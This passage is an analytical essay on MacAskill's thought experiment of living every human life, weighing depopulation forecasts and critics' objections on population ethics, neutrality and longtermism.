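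If 30 billion more people were born and lived 80 years each, they would live 2.4 trillion years in total, compared with 3.7 trillion lived in the past. In MacAskill's comparison with an ordinary lifespan, you would then be about 48 years old instead of five months. With only 9 billion more births, you would be 67.

Spears and Geruso develop the argument in their book *After the Spike* (2025), which opens "Humanity is on a path to depopulation", as Jacobin's *Why Should We Worry About Declining Birth Rates?* (2025) reports. Spears explained to Life & Letters (2025) that they use global depopulation to mean a world population that shrinks generation after generation. The book also makes a separate and more disputed claim, that additional good lives are valuable in themselves, but the number of people who will live in the future depends on whether low fertility lasts.

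Geruso and Spears's best evidence that fertility will stay below replacement comes from 27 countries with good records where the average number of children women have over a lifetime has fallen below 1.9. It has not since risen above 2 in any of them. They also cite a forecast that gives a 90 percent chance of global fertility staying below replacement until 2300. They know of no mechanism that would push the average back to two, since couples choose only the size of their own families.

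The political scientist Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, objects that *After the Spike* dismisses out of hand the possibility that later generations will want more children. That criticism seems too harsh for the 2023 chapter, in which Geruso and Spears explicitly decline to rule out a reversal. But he has a point about the limits of the evidence. The 27 countries have had low fertility for a few decades and went through many of the same social changes, so we can infer a fair amount from them about the next century but very little about the year 5000.

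Some people expect groups with large families, such as the Amish, to grow until they make up most of the population. Geruso and Spears answer that such groups are having fewer children too, that many of their children leave, and that in one set of simulations a group with consistently very high fertility needed about seven centuries to have a major global effect. That is too slow to prevent a decline that takes three or four centuries, but it is very short compared with a future of a million years.

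A large decline followed by recovery or stability would leave MacAskill's conclusion mostly intact. If the population fell to 100 million and stayed there for a million years, 96 percent of your life would still be ahead, and you would be the equivalent of almost three years old. Geruso and Spears don't expect the decline to continue down to the last couple, and call it "silly" to follow the projection that far. They worry that a much smaller humanity, being easier to wipe out and slower to innovate, might not survive a disaster that a larger one could. In *depopulation and longtermism*, his 2025 summary of the published chapter, Geruso describes depopulation as "a risk, not a certainty".

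It is therefore more a reason to separate the average future from the likely one than a refutation of the large estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90 percent chance of 30 billion more births and a 10 percent chance of 100 trillion. The expected number is still about 10 trillion, roughly what MacAskill's million-year scenario gives if people live for 80 years. But there is a 90 percent chance that the person living all these lives would already be middle-aged.

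## How critics have answered it, 2022 to 2026

Much of the criticism of MacAskill's book is about longtermism and would apply even if he had opened the book differently. Logos' *What We Owe the Past* objects that he treats moral progress as if it had little to do with capitalism. In *What do we owe the future, really?*, a May 2026 blog post extracted from his book *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker doubts that world population will average eight billion for hundreds of thousands of years, and thinks that sending people to other stars will almost certainly remain science fiction. If he is right, the imagined life is much shorter than MacAskill's largest figures imply, but the extract doesn't mention the thought experiment. Fewer reviewers respond to the thought experiment itself.

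### Reactions to the passage

Prospect's *The philosophical necessity of long-term thinking* (2022) calls the thought experiment "riveting" but finds Rawls's veil of ignorance even more intuitively compelling. The reviewer doesn't say why, but one likely reason is that people already use something like the veil, as when one child cuts the cake and another chooses the slice, whereas living a hundred billion lives is unlike anything they have done. The veil's advantage is clearest, though, among people alive at the same time. Rawls needed extra assumptions to stop his choosers from leaving nothing to posterity, and MacAskill's thought experiment works without them.

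Philanthropy Daily complains that MacAskill turns a moral problem into numbers. The complaint fairly describes his treatment of farming and childbirth, and the 99.5 percent figure. It is less fair to the slaveholder and the slave, because their role in the passage hardly depends on the percentages. The article leaves them out of its summary.

The article also accuses MacAskill of undervaluing the past, arguing that if we are infants just out of the womb, we should consult the people who came before us. MacAskill could answer that his reader has lived all of those people's lives, and that his questions concern the future because nobody can now improve the past. But past people had hopes for what would come after them, and someone who had lived their lives might want to see those hopes fulfilled. Philanthropy Daily also says the book neglects human dignity, ordered liberty and civic identity,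 though a person with trillions of years ahead of her could care about all of these.

### Allegory, self-interest and acting as one

The fullest response comes from the philosopher Peter Wolfendale, in *The Weight of Forever*. He begins with the title of MacAskill's book, *What We Owe the Future*. We normally owe things to people, not to stretches of time, and Wolfendale thinks MacAskill gets around this by turning the future into a person, namely you. He calls the result "only an allegory, not an argument".

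MacAskill could accept this description, since he argues for longtermism separately and uses the broken bottle to support the claim that future people matter. In his New York Times essay, he writes that future people will have hopes, joys, pains and regrets like anyone else. He thinks we owe something to those people themselves, and the single long life is a way of picturing them all at once.

Wolfendale also objects that MacAskill presents a duty to others as a duty to ourselves, so that self-interest alone would be reason enough to behave responsibly. The obvious reply is that a parent who asks a child, "How would you like it if he took your toy?" is using the child's concern for himself to explain a concern for others that he lacks, not teaching him to be selfish.

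But this reply doesn't address how duties to others differ from prudence. A woman may choose to smoke and accept a higher risk of cancer at seventy, but she may not impose that risk on a stranger who gets none of the pleasure. If all future lives were yours, a generation that burned cheap coal would be like the smoker, whereas in reality it is more like someone who makes a stranger ill. The appeal to self-interest can therefore make harm to future people seem less wrong than it is. MacAskill uses a better image in the essay when he says we should act as trustees for all of humanity. A trustee looks after what belongs to other people and may not gamble with it as if it were her own.

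At the end of the review, Wolfendale objects that ethics shouldn't compel us to "act as one", though it may make the same demands of each of us and may require cooperation. He imagines a future in which nobody may devote a star to art because the star could support another trillion people. He also asks why someone who wanted the greatest total wellbeing wouldn't design one ideal being and fill the universe with copies.

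MacAskill has several replies. He asks only what you would hope people do, and gives nobody the power to enforce those hopes. In the book he calls longtermism "a supplement to commonsense morality, not a replacement for it", and says people aren't blameworthy for having no children. He also wants different societies to experiment with different ways of living. Prospect sees this openness as his best protection against making the wrong values permanent.

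Wolfendale considers these qualifications flimsy. He points to MacAskill's proposed "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity would work out what the most flourishing society would be. Wolfendale fears that humanity would then fix the answer for good, and he thinks every generation should be free to ask the question again.

The qualifications limit what longtermists may do to people, but the separateness of persons remains a problem. If humanity gives up music for something more useful, musicians bear the loss, and they may never have agreed to it.

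The ideal copies raise a different problem. Someone who lived the same excellent life a trillion times couldn't get bored if she remembered nothing from one life to the next, so she would need some other reason to want variety. Wolfendale's reason is that diversity and novelty are valuable in themselves. MacAskill, as Wolfendale reads him, values them only as a means to wellbeing.

### People who will exist and people who might

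Wolfendale also thinks the thought experiment hides a tension in the book. MacAskill compares distance in time with distance in space, which makes future people resemble foreigners, who exist whatever we do. But when he discusses population, he stresses that tiny changes in the timing of conception lead to different children, so our choices determine who will ever live. Readers who imagine living every life themselves can easily miss this difference, because they would live those lives whoever the people turned out to be. Wolfendale thinks this leads readers away from duties to distinct individuals and towards a single duty to make the best possible world.

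Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, makes the same point without discussing the passage. People on the other side of the world exist, but most people in the far future are hypothetical. If a policy leads to Bob's birth instead of Angela's, it isn't better for Angela that she never exists, and Plant doesn't think it is better for Bob that he does. The third premise of MacAskill's case, that we can make future people's lives go better, then seems false.

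Wolfendale himself provides the material for a reply. Philosophers distinguish a duty *de re*, owed to a particular individual, from a duty *de dicto*, owed to whoever fits a description. The hiker should pick up the glass for the sake of whichever child comes down the trail, even if she doesn't know who that will be. Similarly, we can have a duty to ensure that whoever lives in 500 years doesn't inherit a ruined climate, even if our policies affect who those people are. MacAskill's reader can suppose that she will live the lives of whoever comes to exist. If Bob would be happier than Angela, she prefers the policy that leads to Bob's existence.

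This works because there is one life either way, but it stops working when a choice changes the number of lives. Suppose we must choose between a future with ten people at wellbeing 10 and one with thirty people at wellbeing 4, where zero is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

| What the chooser assumes | Ten people at 10 | Thirty people at 4 | Preferred future |
|---|---|---|---|
| She will live every life, and adds up their wellbeing | 100 | 120 | Thirty people |
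| She has an equal chance of being anyone who exists | 10 | 4 | Ten people |
| She has an equal chance of being any of thirty possible people, and not existing counts as 0 | 3.3 | 4 | Thirty people |
| She will live every life, but counts only wellbeing above 2 | 80 | 60 | Ten people |

The chooser in the top row follows the total view, which ranks populations by their total wellbeing, and the chooser in the second row follows the average view, which ranks them by wellbeing per person. The third row shows how much the average view's result depends on assuming that the chooser will exist. If she might be one of the twenty people who never exist in the smaller future, her expected wellbeing there is only one third of 10. But that calculation counts never existing as a life at zero, and many philosophers deny that someone who never exists has any level of wellbeing.

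The last row uses a critical level, a threshold that a life must exceed before adding it makes the world better. Plant explains that MacAskill is uncertain which theory is right and so, strictly speaking, adopts a view of this kind with a low but positive threshold, which in practice is nearly the same as the total view. In this example, the larger future is better if the threshold is below 1, and the smaller if it is above 1.

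MacAskill asks the reader to imagine living all the future lives, but doesn't specify which of these assumptions to make. The reader can't start from a fixed list of lives, because the list depends on her choice. If each life lasts 80 years, she must choose between 800 very good years and 2,400 mediocre ones, and self-interest doesn't settle which to choose. Chappell, in *Puzzles for everyone*, finds it implausible that an enormous number of drab, barely positive moments would be better for you than a century in utopia.

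Both simple rules also have consequences that are hard to accept. In his Astral Codex Ten *Book Review*, Scott Alexander imagines five billion people in hell, each at a welfare level of −100. Adding another five billion at −90 raises the average to −95, so the average view counts this as an improvement even though total suffering nearly doubles.

Alexander objects to the total view by retelling the argument for what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. It starts with five billion people whose wellbeing is 100, the highest level possible. Five billion more are added at 80, taking nothing from the others. This world, which averages 90, is then replaced with a more equal one in which all ten billion are at 95. Each step looks like an improvement, but repeating the process enough times leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Alexander's figure of a trillion people at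 0.01 is too small, since their total wellbeing is 10 billion, compared with 500 billion at the start. It would take more than 50 trillion such people to exceed the original total. MacAskill accepts the conclusion as a drawback of the total view. Alexander would rather stay with the original five billion and give up on finding a consistent theory.

### The dispute over neutrality

Other critics think we should deny that adding happy people improves the world, a view known as the intuition of neutrality. *The New Moral Mathematics*, Setiya's Boston Review essay on the book, describes a choice that depends on this view, between saving a million people today and reducing the chance of early extinction by one in a million. A utilitarian should reduce the chance of extinction, because a millionth of 8 trillion future lives is 8 million. Someone who expected to live all those lives, and cared only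 about the total, would agree. But if adding those 8 trillion people doesn't improve the world, reducing the risk saves only a millionth of the 8 billion people alive now, or 8,000 lives in expectation, and saving the million is clearly better.

Wolfendale sets out MacAskill's two arguments against neutrality. One starts from the fact that almost any long-term policy changes who is born. If adding people is always neutral, MacAskill argues, a policy that prevents climate change can't make the distant future better, since it only replaces one set of people with another.

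The other argument concerns a woman with a vitamin deficiency. She can have a child now who will suffer from migraines, take supplements and later have a child who won't, or have no child. According to neutrality, having either child is neither better nor worse than having none. If that means "equally good", then each birth is as good as having no child, so the two births are equally good. But it is plainly better to wait, so MacAskill rejects neutrality.

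Setiya denies that "neither better nor worse" means "equally good". Becoming a philosopher is neither better nor worse than becoming a poet, and philosophers call such options *on a par*. But it doesn't follow that being an unemployed philosopher is as good as being an employed one. Similarly, having either child can be on a par with having no child, even though having the healthy child is better than having the one with migraines. This seems to defeat the argument as MacAskill states it. Even Chappell, who rejects neutrality, concedes in the comments on his post that parity isn't supposed to carry over from one comparison to the next as equality does.

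Wolfendale adds that the intuition is easier to state as a conditional duty, an approach he credits to Johann Frick. You may have a child or not, but if you do, you should avoid giving it a life of migraines. A conditional duty also answers the argument about climate policy. We may have no duty to ensure that people exist in the year 3000, but if they do, we should leave them a habitable planet.

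Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, instead restricts neutrality to cases where no other outcome would have been better for the added people. This deals with Alexander's version of the vitamin case, in which the woman is already pregnant and could protect the child she is carrying. It doesn't obviously extend to MacAskill's version, in which waiting leads to a different child, so the one with migraines couldn't have been born without them.

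Chappell objects that neutrality implies utopia is no better than a lifeless rock, and that a good enough party for people now alive could make up for the extinction of everyone who would have come later. He also points out that nobody is neutral about extra time in their own life. We think an early death is bad because it deprives someone of good years, so he asks why good lives that never begin should count for nothing.

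Chappell, like MacAskill, compares adding lives to the world with adding years to a life. Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, gives a reason to resist the comparison. Extra years make an existing person better off than she would otherwise have been, but creating a happy person doesn't make her better off, because if she hadn't been created, there would have been nobody to be worse off.

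Bramble imagines a distant utopia whose inhabitants have achieved everything they wanted to. They unanimously decide to have no children, and humanity ends peacefully. Bramble sees nothing to regret in this, even though trillions of happy people will never live. MacAskill's thought experiment would turn the utopians' decision into your own early death, but no one in Bramble's story dies early.

In another of Bramble's cases, you have a wand that can create trillions of happy beings in a remote part of the universe, but you put it down and get on with your life. Bramble thinks you have done nothing bad. MacAskill can partly agree, since he doesn't claim that we are required to create happy people, only that the world is better with them in it. But he must still say that by putting down the wand you passed up an improvement larger than anything in human history, which is hard to believe.

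Not everyone who fears extinction does so because of the number of lives lost. Setiya, quoted by Long Now Boston, suggests caring instead about continuing the human story, which still has problems to resolve, such as injustice and ignorance. That would give us a reason to survive the next century without implying that a future of 100 trillion people is ten times better than one of 10 trillion.

### Hoping and knowing

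Regina Rini argued in the Times Literary Supplement, in a passage that Wolfendale quotes, that even if you knew you would live all the future lives, you might have no idea what to ask of people today. She compares planning for the needs of star-faring people millions of years from now to Pleistocene chieftains storing sharpened flint for twenty-first-century spears. The flint would have been just as useless if the chieftains had been perfectly altruistic or had expected to live our lives themselves.

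MacAskill accepts much of this. He says that someone in 1500 who wanted to improve the present would have had little idea what to do. He therefore recommends taking actions that look good on many views of the future, keeping options open, and learning more. His own Pleistocene example is a better guide than Rini's to what longtermists want. Early hunters helped drive many large animals to extinction. They couldn't have known what we would need, but with some knowledge of ecology they could have known that extinction is permanent. Avoiding irreversible losses takes much less foresight than providing what people will need in the distant future.

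It is harder to show that anyone has deliberately made the distant future better. MacAskill's main historical example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might not have happened without the early abolitionists. Plant suspects that others would have had the same ideas before long. Even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, he says, that would be a magnificent achievement, but 300 years is very short on a scale of a million. The historical record gives us little reason to be confident that our attempts to improve distant societies will work, though lasting influence is still possible, particularly if a catastrophe could end humanity.

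### The lives left out

The thought experiment includes only human lives, starting with the first *Homo sapiens*, so you never live as a Neanderthal, a pig or a chicken. Later in the book MacAskill considers animals, using the total mass of their neurons as a rough guide to how much each group matters. He concludes that farming makes the lives of livestock bad overall. According to Wolfendale, he also thinks that the loss of wild animal populations has probably been good on balance, because most wild animals have miserable lives.

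If you had to live every animal life too, human lives would be a tiny fraction of the lives you lived. You would probably care less about whether there were ten billion humans or one billion, and far more about how they treated animals. You might even want fewer forests, if MacAskill is right about the lives of the animals in them. In his essay, MacAskill lists factory farming, alongside carbon emissions, as a trend we should reverse. A reader who imagined living only human lives would have no self-interested reason to reverse factory farming, except where it also harms people.
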